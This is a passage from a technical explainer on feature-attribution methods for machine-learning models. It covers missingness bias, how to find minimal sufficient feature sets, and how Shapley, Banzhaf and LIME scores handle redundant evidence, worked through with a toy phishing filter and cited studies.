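One measure of missingness bias uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies are the same. Suppose a model predicts a tumour in 50% of complete scans but only 10% of masked ones. The bias is then 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. Because the measure uses only overall frequencies, it would still be zero if masking changed the prediction on many scans, half from tumour to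 no tumour and half the other way.

Analysts can reduce the bias by filling gaps with more realistic content, retraining the model on masked inputs or changing its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy that leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear correction to its output scores, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the complete inputs. On the brain scans, the correction improved explanations from SHAP and from LIME, another common attribution method, by a standard measure of whether the top-ranked features preserve the prediction. However, the correction is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so it could also weaken some real effects of removal.

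### A route that appears only after removal

Removing words can create a sufficient set even when we know exactly how the model works. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, describe a program that scores the taste of a beer from a review. It matches each opinion word to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell", and returns the score of the opinion matched to taste. One review reads "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The program matches the first "amazing" to taste and gives the top score of 1. It matches the second "amazing" to smell, so the second one does not affect the score.

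If we blank out everything except "Tastes" and the second "amazing", the word "smell" is gone, so the nearest aspect word becomes "Tastes" and the taste score is 1 again. A search for minimal sufficient sets will then find two, one with each "amazing", and the output will look overdetermined. In another review, "Tastes good, refreshing.", both opinions are about taste, and either would have produced the same score of 0.6. The search finds two sets there as well, so its results don't distinguish that case from the spurious one.

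Camburu and colleagues point out that Shapley values do better here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. The second has a nonzero value because it raises the score from 0 to 1 in 2 of the 24 orders of the four relevant words, and 2/24 is about 0.08. In those two orders, it is added straight after "Tastes", before "smell" and the first "amazing".

The spurious set is also not an abductive explanation, because it doesn't guarantee the output. If we keep "Tastes" and the second "amazing" and restore "smell", but leave the first "amazing" blank, the taste score falls to 0. If we keep "Tastes" and the first "amazing" instead, the score never falls to 0, whichever other words we restore.

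### Giving a duplicate no credit

Some researchers think that a duplicate should get no credit at all. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, score a column by how much it tells us about the model's output beyond what a few closely related columns already tell us. The score describes a column's importance over a whole dataset, so it doesn't explain a single output. Write Q for the output, X for the column and K for its related columns. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is

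MCIR = 2U / (U + J), where U = I(Q; X | K) and J = I(Q; X, K).

U is the information about the output that X adds once we know K, and J is the information that X and K carry together. The score is 0 when X adds nothing and 1 when X carries information about the output but K alone carries none.

The related column for the unread copy x2 is x1. Once we know x1 we know the output, so x2 adds nothing and scores 0. But if we score x1 with x2 as its related column, x1 also scores 0, even though it is the only column the model reads. Both columns then score 0, as they did with leave-one-out. To give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, the analyst has to condition x2 on x1 but not x1 on x2. Sengupta and colleagues say that statistical dependence alone can't show which of two exact duplicates is the "original". Someone has to get that information from outside the data, for example by reading the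 model's code.

MCIR treats a rule with two routes differently from data with two copies. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if either of two independent coin-flip columns is 1. Once we know one column, the other adds half a bit of information about the output on average, and together they carry about 0.81 bits. Each column therefore scores 2 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.81), or about 0.76. In the experiments, MCIR had the clearest advantage when the researchers added near-duplicate columns themselves. Its comparisons with other methods on real data were mixed.

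A zero for a duplicate can mislead someone who doesn't know about the copy. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, show the duplication by giving each column three numbers: the information the column on its own carries about the target, the extra information it carries in combination with other columns, and the part of the total that other columns repeat. With x1 as the target, x1 and x2 would each carry one bit, all of it redundant. An analyst can see that the columns matter and that either could replace the other. But the method describes the data, so the numbers would be the same whichever column the model read.

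### Repeating the analysis with a different removal method

To test whether a finding depends on the removal method, an analyst should first state it as a claim about sets, such as "{B, C} is sufficient for the flag". The analyst can then recalculate v for those sets with each method. Scores are harder to compare because they can change between methods even when the sufficient sets stay the same. It also helps to run the model with every feature removed. If the model still produces the output, the blank input is itself evidence for that output, and the analyst needs a different replacement for removed features.

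The second method should have a different weakness from the first. For the beer review, we could replace "smell" with "appearance", another aspect word, instead of blanking it out. The program then matches the second "amazing" to appearance, which removes the spurious route and leaves the route through the first "amazing".

Suppose we call a set of features sufficient only when every replacement of the other features preserves the output. Then any set that is sufficient under independent removal is also sufficient under conditional removal, because independent removal uses values from every row, including the rows that match the kept values. A set that is sufficient only under conditional removal, such as {x2}, depends on correlations in the data. If a set passes or fails only when blanks replace the removed features, the analyst should suspect that the blanks caused the result.

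When a column gets credit only under conditional removal, the analyst can check whether the model uses it by changing that column alone. Testing one starting row isn't enough, because another route can hide the effect, as the low income hid the rule about marital status. If changing the column doesn't change the output from any starting row, the model doesn't use it.

Analysts who don't need to know which copy the model uses can treat the copies as one feature. Chen and colleagues note that the two removal methods agree when the features are independent. If we remove x1 and x2 only as a pair, both methods give the pair a score of 1, and the invented row with x1 = −1 and x2 = 1 never arises.

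The reverse experiment is to add a copy of a feature. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose testing explanations by adding a column αx + √(1 − α²)Z, where x is an existing column and Z is independent noise. As α approaches 1, the new column becomes a perfect copy of x, and they require the explanation to approach the one obtained without the new column. An analyst can add this column without giving the model access to it. Independent removal leaves the original scores unchanged, but conditional removal gives the copy a share of the credit, so x1's score drops from 1 to 1/2 even though the model and its output are the same.

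## Finding the sufficient sets

Once an analyst has chosen a removal method, running the model gives v(S) for any set of features S. The analyst can test all 16 subsets of four features, but 40 features have more than a trillion subsets. Most inputs have too many subsets to test them all, so the analyst has to search for the sufficient sets. A few quick tests can show whether there is more than one.

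### A cheap screen for redundancy

The screen runs the model with each feature removed, then with each feature kept alone, and then with the leading candidates removed together. For n features, the single-feature tests take 2n runs. In the phishing example, the message is still flagged when any one feature is removed, and only the link (A) triggers a flag when kept alone. These results show that the output is overdetermined. The link is enough for a flag, but the message is still flagged without it, so the other features must contain another route.

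*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the same pattern in photographs. For some images, a small patch was enough for the classifier to recognize the object, but removing that patch did not reduce the classifier's confidence. The researchers took this as a hint that such images had several explanations, so they searched for more than one.

The last step is to remove the link (A) together with each of the other features in turn. Removing A and the demand (B) together has an effect of 1, while their separate effects add up to 0. A joint effect far above the sum of the separate effects shows that the output persisted without either feature because the other remained. When a route needs both features, the joint effect is below the sum. In the message without a link, removing either B or the password request (C) has an effect of 1, and so does removing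 both, although the separate effects add up to 2.

The screen can still miss redundancy. Suppose a rule has three routes of two features each, and an input contains all six features. Every test gives zero even though all six features contribute, because no feature is enough alone and removing any one or two leaves at least one route intact.

### Deleting features until no more can go

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm for finding a minimal sufficient set. The algorithm starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time in a fixed order. If the remaining features are still sufficient, the removed feature stays out. Otherwise, the algorithm puts it back. The table shows two runs on the phishing message.

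| Step | Order A, B, C, D | Order D, B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove A: still flagged, so drop A | Remove D: still flagged, so drop D |
| 2 | Remove B: not flagged, so keep B | Remove B: still flagged, so drop B |
| 3 | Remove C: not flagged, so keep C | Remove C: still flagged, so drop C |
| 4 | Remove D: still flagged, so drop D | Remove A: not flagged, so keep A |
| Result | {B, C} | {A} |

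Each run returns one correct route, and the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features determines which one. If it tries A before B and C, it drops A and ends with {B, C}. If it tries B or C first, it breaks the {B, C} route and has to keep A. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 give {B, C} and 16 give {A}. Trying a route's members last will find that route, but this doesn't help an analyst who doesn't yet know the routes. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) criticizes the common assumption that a prediction has only one correct explanation in terms of its features, when there is often more than one.

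Bassan and colleagues' experiments show how much the deletion order can affect the size of the resulting set. On a credit dataset, deleting features in lexicographic order returned sets averaging 12.42 features. When they ordered the features by how sensitive the output was to them, the average fell to 3.82. On a breast cancer dataset, the two orders gave averages of 16.58 and 16.27, while the smallest sufficient sets averaged 4.00. A minimal set, meaning one from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, can therefore be about four times as large as the smallest sufficient set.

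The algorithm also assumes that adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. If an extra feature can cancel the output, the algorithm may keep a feature early on that it could drop later in the run. In that case, the analyst should go through the remaining features again.

### Masking one route to find the next

Repeating the deletion algorithm in a new order may simply return the same set. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, avoid this by masking each set they find before looking for another. They treat the model as having made a decision when its output reaches a threshold. Their method has three steps:

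1. Mask the features one at a time until none remain, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least.
2. Restore them in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form a *sufficient input subset*.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the search on the remaining features. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold together.

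In the phishing example, removing any one feature leaves the flag in place, so the first choice is a tie. Suppose the method masks A. It masks D next, because losing B or C would stop the flag. It masks B and C last, then restores them, which gives {B, C}. The next round keeps those two masked, so only A and D remain, and it returns {A}. The greeting (D) can't trigger a flag on its own, so the search stops. Breaking the tie differently gives the same two sets, possibly in the other order.

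The method works here because the two routes have no features in common. It fails on the earlier example with minimal sufficient sets {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Whichever set it finds first, it then masks feature 1, so it can't find the other. It therefore reports one route without indicating that another exists. Carter and colleagues chose non-overlapping sets deliberately, to keep the search manageable and the results short. Masking all the returned sets together is guaranteed to change the decision, but a feature outside those sets may still contribute. If the method returns {1, 2}, for example, features 3 and 4 look irrelevant.

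For p features and k returned sets, the method needs on the order of p²k runs of the model. Carter and colleagues applied it to networks trained on text, images and DNA. For a network that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews, it found three separate sufficient subsets in one positive review. For networks that predict which proteins bind to a DNA sequence, the subsets matched known binding patterns more closely than those from other methods, across 422 datasets. This is good evidence that the subsets show what the networks used if the networks learned the real biology, though a network could also predict well by using something else. Subsets taken from one model usually didn't lead a second model to the same decision, even though the two performed similarly, so they can't be assumed to hold for other models trained on the same task.

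### Listing every route

An analyst who also needs the overlapping routes can search for them using the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets. At each step, the analyst proposes a minimal set that shares a feature with every contrastive set found so far and contains none of the sufficient sets already found. If the model gives the same output for the proposed set, it is a new minimal sufficient set. If not, the features outside it contain a new contrastive set, which the analyst finds by restoring those features one at a time, leaving out any that would bring the output back.

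| Proposed set | Flagged? | New set found |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | contrastive set {A, B} |
| {A} | yes | sufficient set {A} |
| {B} | no | contrastive set {A, C} |
| {B, C} | yes | sufficient set {B, C} |

In the first row, the analyst starts with an empty message and restores D and then C without causing a flag. Restoring either A or B would now cause a flag, so {A, B} is a contrastive set. After the fourth row, a new proposal would need to share a feature with both {A, B} and {A, C} without containing A or the pair {B, C}. No such set exists, so the list is complete. Running the deletion algorithm in every order would also find every route, but there are more than 3.6 million orders for just ten features.

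Like the deletion algorithm, the guarantee depends on the assumption that adding features never cancels the output. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls such a classifier monotonic and proves that each of its sufficient sets shares pixels with each set whose removal changes the label. For other classifiers, the two kinds of set can have no pixels in common if the analyst tests sufficiency with only one replacement for the missing pixels. The beer-review program is not monotonic, because restoring the word "smell" can cancel a score that seemed secure. The search may then miss routes or list false ones.

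### How many sufficient regions images have

The phishing filter was built to have two routes, so it doesn't show how common overdetermination is in trained models. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) studied the VGG network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence in its original label. They used beam search, which builds several sets at once, one patch at a time, and keeps the most promising sets after each step. About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the image.

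The paper's tables give inconsistent counts of separate sets per image. For the widest search, one table gives an average of 1.87 sets with no patches in common, and two as the most common number. Another gives one such set for 79% of images, two for 15%, and three or four for 3%. By the second table, about 18% of images have two or more separate routes, but the first implies about half or more. The search explores only some combinations, so it may also miss routes. However, blurring the hidden patches instead of blacking them out may leave some information in them, which would make small sets look more sufficient than they are.

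Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 13 networks and 5,000 images. They found an average of 6.76 to 12.59 minimal sufficient sets per image, depending on the network. Sets that differ in a single patch count separately, and many sets must overlap. The network with the most sets averaged 12.59 sets of 5.50 patches, which would take about 69 patches if none were shared, but each image has only 49. The figures therefore don't show that a typical photograph contains seven or more independent pieces of evidence.

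Training also affects the number of sets. Jiang and colleagues compared two transformers, networks that relate all parts of an image to one another, with versions trained to imitate an older convolutional network. The imitating versions had more sets, and the sets were smaller. The number of sets rose from 8.95 to 10.22 for one design and from 7.89 to 10.06 for the other. An analyst can't assume that a retrained model has the same routes as the old one, even if its accuracy is similar.

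An explanation that shows only one sufficient region can make an image classifier look more reliable than it is. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, a tool that ranks pixels by their approximate degree of responsibility and uses the ranking to extract several sufficient regions. The user can choose how much the regions may overlap. For a photograph labelled "tennis racket", MultEX found two regions that included part of the racket and a third that showed part of the player's shorts. The network's confidence was about 0.23 for each racket region and 0.25 for the shorts, a mistake that a racket region alone would not have revealed.

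Chockler and colleagues count a region as sufficient if "tennis racket" is still the most likely label, even at low confidence. Shitole and colleagues instead count any region whose score passes a chosen threshold, which Chockler and colleagues criticize because it can produce thousands of explanations for one image. The masking colour also matters, as it did for the brain scans. A region of shorts on a blank background may score lower if the background is a different colour.

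Some kinds of image may have only one route. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX, a related tool that can find multiple explanations, and reports that no image in its medical datasets had more than one. A scan with a single lesion may offer less redundant evidence than a photograph of a bird, which has a beak, wings and a tail. The difference could also come from the networks or from how the tool searches.

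### What the search costs

Sometimes there are too many routes to list. Suppose a filter flags any message with at least 10 of 20 warning signs, and one message has all 20. Every choice of ten signs is a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 of them. Removing any 11 signs leaves nine, too few to flag the message, so there are also 167,960 contrastive sets, and the duality search has to find both kinds. Nobody could use a list that long, so it is better to report the rule, "any 10 of these 20". The analyst can guess this rule from a sample of the sets if the features look interchangeable.

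Finding a single smallest set is also hard for a general neural network if the analyst wants proof that the set is sufficient, meaning that it fixes the output whatever values the other features take. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, cite a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The worst case needs exponentially many calls to a verifier, a program that checks whether a network's output holds over a whole range of inputs. Each call is NP-hard, so no known method can answer every one quickly. The deletion algorithm needs only one call per feature, but the set it returns may not be the smallest. Finding one set doesn't make the next easier to find either, since Chockler and colleagues prove that identifying a different explanation of an image belongs to the same complexity class as identifying the first.

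Bassan and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable for *neural additive models*, which give each feature its own small network and add up the results. We can write the phishing filter in this form, because 2A + B + C ≥ 2 gives the same flags as the original rule. The message scores 4, so it can lose 2 points and still be flagged. Removing the greeting doesn't change the score, removing the demand or the password request lowers it by 1, and removing the link lowers it by 2. To find the smallest sufficient set, we start by removing the features that lower the score least. Removing D, B and C brings the score down to exactly 2 and leaves {A}.

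In a real additive model, the analyst doesn't know exactly how far each feature could lower the score. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to calculate bounds for each small network until they can rank the features, then use binary search to find where to stop in the ranking, so the number of checks on the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. On the breast cancer data, this took an average of 36 seconds, compared with more than 630 for the deletion algorithm. On a dataset of home-equity loan applications, it took 318 seconds, compared with 146 and 250 for the two deletion orders, but it found smaller sets.

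Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples was much faster, but only 31% of the resulting sets on one credit dataset and 25% on the other were truly sufficient. The samples had missed values of the features outside the set that would have changed the output. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, so most analysts test sufficiency by sampling. They should therefore claim sufficiency only for the replacement values they tried.

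Purely additive models can't represent features that modify each other's effects. Refaeli and colleagues prove that letting each component combine even a small, fixed number of features makes the problem as hard as it is for general networks. They propose two ways around this. One is to let features interact only within small, non-overlapping groups and treat each group as a single component. The other is to use a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which each component can be given its own worst value for a feature, even when two components share that feature.

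For example, suppose one component contributes −2 when a feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another contributes 3 when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can vary without changing a positive prediction. The stricter definition counts −2 from both components, as if the feature were 0 and 1 at once, and gets −4, so it keeps a feature that isn't needed. Its sets are always sufficient but can be larger than necessary. In tests on nine datasets, the stricter definition produced smaller sets on average than both deletion orders on four datasets, and the method with separate groups did so on all nine.

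These advances don't solve the problem of multiple routes, because the algorithms return only one smallest set. On the phishing message, they would report {A} and leave out {B, C}. The experiments on interactions also let the other features vary only within a small distance of their actual values. On the breast cancer data, the sets from the separate-groups method averaged 1.6% of the features, or less than one feature per patient. In many cases no feature had to be fixed, because no small change could alter the prediction. That is useful evidence that the predictions are stable, but it doesn't show which features would have produced them if the others had been missing.

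### Measuring what a list leaves out

Watson and colleagues present an algorithm called LENS that returns a list of sufficient sets. It goes through candidate sets from smaller to larger and estimates each one's probability of sufficiency by sampling. If the probability reaches a chosen threshold, LENS keeps the set and skips any larger sets that contain it. It then measures how much of the model's behaviour the list covers by calculating the list's *cumulative necessity*, the share of cases with the output that contain at least one listed set.

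With the sixteen equally likely messages from before and a threshold of 1, LENS returns {A} and {B, C}, which have a cumulative necessity of 1. A list with only {A} would score 0.8, so the analyst could tell that there was another route. But the threshold has to be strict. At 0.75, the demand and the password request each qualify alone, and LENS returns {A}, {B} and {C}. The cumulative necessity is still 1, even though neither {B} nor {C} guarantees the output by itself.

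Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors, a method that returns a single rule meant to be sufficient for the output. On 100 cases from a German credit dataset, they required explanations from both methods to have a probability of sufficiency of at least 0.9. LENS always met this target, but Anchors missed it in 14% of cases. At every size from one to nine features, the sets LENS found were also more sufficient than SHAP's top-ranked features. The comparison with SHAP favors LENS, because LENS picks sets by their sufficiency and SHAP does not.

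One of their text examples shows why a list of sufficient sets still needs checking. A network rated the words "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. LENS found that "choose" alone was enough for that rating, and so was "even". Yet replacing either word flipped the rating, although the other was still there. The rest of the words must have been able to cancel the effect of either one, so neither guaranteed the output. An analyst can catch this by restoring the other features around each supposed route.

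LENS has to consider every subset of the features, which makes it impractical for raw images or long texts. Watson and colleagues recommend grouping the input into a few meaningful parts. For their spam experiments, they reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. Grouping makes a complete search possible, but it hides any redundancy within a part. For example, two suspicious phrases in the same sentence would count as one feature.

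### Asking for one set that is both sufficient and necessary

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) takes a different approach and looks for one set that preserves the output when kept and destroys it when removed. The method scores a set S by how far it falls short of each goal:

α · |v(N) − v(S)| + (1 − α) · |v(N without S) − v(none)|

The first part is the change in the output when we keep only S. The second is how far the output remains from its baseline when we remove S. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The analyst looks for the set with the lowest score, up to a chosen size. The paper allows other distance measures, but the absolute difference is enough here.

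For the phishing message with α = 1/2, {A} scores 0.5 because keeping it preserves the flag, but removing it doesn't stop the flag. The other route, {B, C}, scores 0.5 for the same reason. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} both score 0, the best possible result, because keeping either pair preserves the flag and removing either pair lets the message through. If the analyst allows two features, these pairs tie for first.

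The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a set can meet both goals with fewer features than the sufficient and necessary sets have in total. It applies the method to brain scans, photographs of faces and census data on income, and argues that the combined search can reveal important features that a search for only one property would miss. In the phishing example, the combined search finds a feature from the second route, which a search for the smallest sufficient set would leave out. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* likewise reports that sets of pixels with both properties are generally larger than sets that are only sufficient.

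The combined set helps someone who wants a single region to keep or remove, but it doesn't describe the routes. A reader who sees {A, B} can't tell that the link alone was enough, or that the demand needed a password request that isn't in the set. If the software breaks the tie the other way, the reader sees {A, C} and may conclude that the demand played no part.

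## Scores from removing features in combination

A chart of feature importance needs one number per feature, which a list of sufficient sets doesn't provide. Leave-one-out provides these numbers, but it assigns zero to the link (A), the demand (B) and the password request (C). Other methods also measure a feature's effect when some of the other features are already missing, then average these effects. How they average determines how much credit each route gets.

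### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, used above for the beer review, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To calculate it, we add the features one at a time in every possible order and average the change each one makes to the output, as *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains. The greeting (D) never changes the phishing filter's output, so it scores 0 and we can leave it out of the orders.

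| Order of adding | Feature that triggers the flag |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

The link triggers the flag in four of the six orders, so it scores 2/3. The demand and the password request score 1/6 each.

Many orders put the same features ahead of feature i, so we can group them and sum over sets instead:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], over all sets S that don't contain i

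The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one feature, and 1/3 when it contains both of the others. The link changes the output when we add it to the empty set, to B alone or to C alone, which gives 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. The demand changes the output only when we add it to C alone, which gives 1/6.

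Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(none), the output for the whole input minus the output with every feature removed. Game theorists call this property *efficiency*. Leave-one-out scores can fall short of that total, as they do for the phishing message, or exceed it. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm's spending on a foreign good, which is amount × price × exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Undoing each change separately gives leave-one-out scores of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The Shapley values are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

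Covert and colleagues list properties besides efficiency that many scores share, such as giving equal scores to features with equal effects and zero to a feature that never has an effect. Only the Shapley value has all of these properties and efficiency. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a version of this result to argue that methods which add up scores should use Shapley values, and they introduced SHAP to estimate them. This argument is weaker if the scores don't need to add up to the output.

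When adding a feature never cancels the output, a feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when it contributes, meaning that it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. If it belongs to such a set, then in some orders it is added right after the set's other members and triggers the output. Conversely, if adding it ever triggers the output, it must belong to some minimal sufficient set. Shapley values therefore distinguish the demand from the greeting, which leave-one-out did not.

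A positive Shapley value doesn't show that the output needed the feature. *MinShap* (2026), which is about choosing features for a whole dataset, gives an example in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the target, with independent noise added at each step. Once we know X₃, the other two add no information about the target. But X₁ explains one unit of the target's variance in the two orders out of six that add it first, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The smallest useful set of features is X₃ alone, but a ranking by Shapley value doesn't show how many features to keep.

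### Averaging over subsets

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It averages the same changes in output as the Shapley value but gives every set of other features equal weight:

ψᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], over all sets S that don't contain i

If we leave out the greeting again, we can add the link to four sets of features: the empty set, the demand alone, the password request alone, and both together. Adding it changes the output in all but the last, so the link scores 3/4. The demand changes the output only when we add it to the password request alone, and the password request only when we add it to the demand alone, so each scores 1/4. The greeting scores 0.

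These scores add up to 1.25, so they aren't shares of the output. The Banzhaf value has a property called *2-efficiency* in place of efficiency, which means that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. Merging the demand and the password request gives a feature that is sufficient alone, and its Banzhaf value is 1/2, which equals 1/4 + 1/4. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the Shapley values of the two separate features add up to only 1/3.

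Merging also lowers the link's score from 2/3 or 3/4, depending on the method, to 1/2 under both, because the filter now has two interchangeable routes of one feature each. The scores therefore depend partly on whether an analyst groups words into sentences before scoring them. Shapley values in particular favour routes with fewer features, since a route of two features is complete only after we have added both.

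### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Another way to score features is to remove many random sets of them, record the outputs, and fit a simple model to the results. A *linear surrogate* predicts the output as a constant plus a score for each feature kept. Ordinary least squares chooses the constant and scores that minimize the total squared error. If we keep each feature independently with probability 1/2, the fitted scores approach the Banzhaf values as the number of samples grows.

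*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) has a short proof:

1. Let zᵢ be 1/2 when we keep feature i and −1/2 when we remove it. Its average is 0 and the average of its square is 1/4. Because the coin tosses are independent, zᵢ and zⱼ are uncorrelated for different features.
2. When the predictors are uncorrelated, least squares finds each score separately. The score for feature i is the average of v·zᵢ divided by the average of zᵢ², or 4 times the average of v·zᵢ.
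3. Feature i is present in half the samples, so that expression equals the average output with i minus the average output without it. Pairing each set that lacks i with the same set plus i turns this into the Banzhaf formula.

In the phishing example, the filter flags every message with a link and a quarter of those without one, so the link's score is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. It flags 3/4 of the messages with a demand and 1/2 of those without one, so the demand's score is 1/4, and the password request's score is the same. The fitted model has a constant of 0. It predicts 0.75 for the link alone and 0.5 for the demand and password request together, although the filter gives 1 in both cases, and it predicts 1.25 for the whole message. No set of linear scores can reproduce this rule exactly, because the demand and the password request have no effect separately but trigger a flag together.

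Covert and colleagues show that the same regression gives several other scores when the samples are weighted differently. The Shapley weight for a set S is (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. For four features, this is 1/4 for each set of one or three and 1/8 for each set of two. The weight is infinite for the empty and complete messages, so the fitted model must match the filter on both, and the scores add up to 1.

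| Samples used or weighting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message and messages missing one feature (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty message and messages with one feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All sets weighted equally (Banzhaf) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley weights | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| LIME's weights with σ = 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 | about 0 |

LIME is a linear surrogate that gives more weight to samples closer to the original input. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the default weight in LIME's popular implementation as exp(−(1 − √(|S|/n))² / σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls as we remove more features. I used σ = 0.25 for the table. A very large σ gives every set nearly the same weight, so the scores approach the Banzhaf values. As σ approaches zero, LIME becomes leave-one-out, and the scores for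 the phishing message all approach zero. Two analysts using LIME on the same message can therefore disagree about whether the filter used the link because they chose different values of σ.

The default settings are often wide enough to avoid that extreme. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds that the default width for tables is large when there are about ten features. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that with a large width, a patch scores highly when the model's output is much higher with the patch than without it, which is similar to the Banzhaf value.

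LIME usually differs from the Banzhaf value in a second way, by including only a chosen number of features in the explanation. The original paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), sets this limit to keep the explanation readable. If we allow only one feature for the phishing message, the link is the natural choice, and the explanation omits the second route. If two features are interchangeable and we allow only one, the choice between them is arbitrary. According to the paper, a linear explanation also may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. An input with redundant routes is an example, since removing one feature has no effect until another is gone.

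RISE, a method for images, scores a patch by the average output when the patch is present, without subtracting the average output when it is absent. For the phishing message, scoring this way gives the probabilities of sufficiency calculated earlier, so even the greeting gets 0.625. A reader has to compare RISE scores with the overall rate of flags before concluding that a feature matters.

### What happens to the scores when evidence is repeated

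Suppose an input has k interchangeable features and each is sufficient alone. The first feature we add gets all the credit, and each feature comes first in 1/k of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k. A feature gets Banzhaf credit only when all the others are missing, which is true for one of the 2ᵏ⁻¹ subsets of the other features, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

| Interchangeable features | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
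|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

*Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) calls this *dilution* when it happens to correlated features. An analyst who hides scores below 0.1 from a chart would hide all five features in the Banzhaf column, although any one of them could have produced the output on its own. A low score may therefore mean either that the model hardly uses a feature or that the input repeats it many times.

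Repetition also makes Banzhaf values hard to estimate. With 20 interchangeable features, the output disappears only when we remove all 20, which happens in about one random sample in a million. In 5,000 samples, there is about a 0.5% chance of seeing this at least once. Otherwise every recorded output is the same, and the fitted model gives every feature a score of zero. Sampling random orders avoids this problem because each order starts from the empty input, and whichever of the 20 features is added first gets the credit. The analyst still needs many orders to see that the 20 scores are equal.

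Repeating one route takes credit from the others. If the phishing message contains the malicious link twice, each copy has a Shapley value of 5/12. The link's combined credit rises from 2/3 to 5/6, while the demand's falls from 1/6 to 1/12. With Banzhaf values, the copies get 3/8 each and still total 3/4, but the demand's value again halves, to 1/8. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the analyst has to decide which features count as separate and which are redundant. That decision affects the explanation, and the Shapley formula provides no way to make it.

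*Explaining the Unexplained* proposes to prevent dilution by ignoring a feature's effect whenever a near-identical feature is already present. Averaging only the remaining effects gives each of two perfect copies the score it would have had alone. But the scores then add up to more than the output, so the corrected method lacks the property that distinguishes the Shapley value from the alternatives.

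### The same scores for "and" and "or"

Dilution matters more because a reader may not be able to tell from the scores that it has occurred. For example, one filter flags a message only if it has both features A and B, while another flags a message if it has either. Each receives a message with both features.

| | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| v(none), v(A), v(B), v(A, B) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
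| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Banzhaf values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

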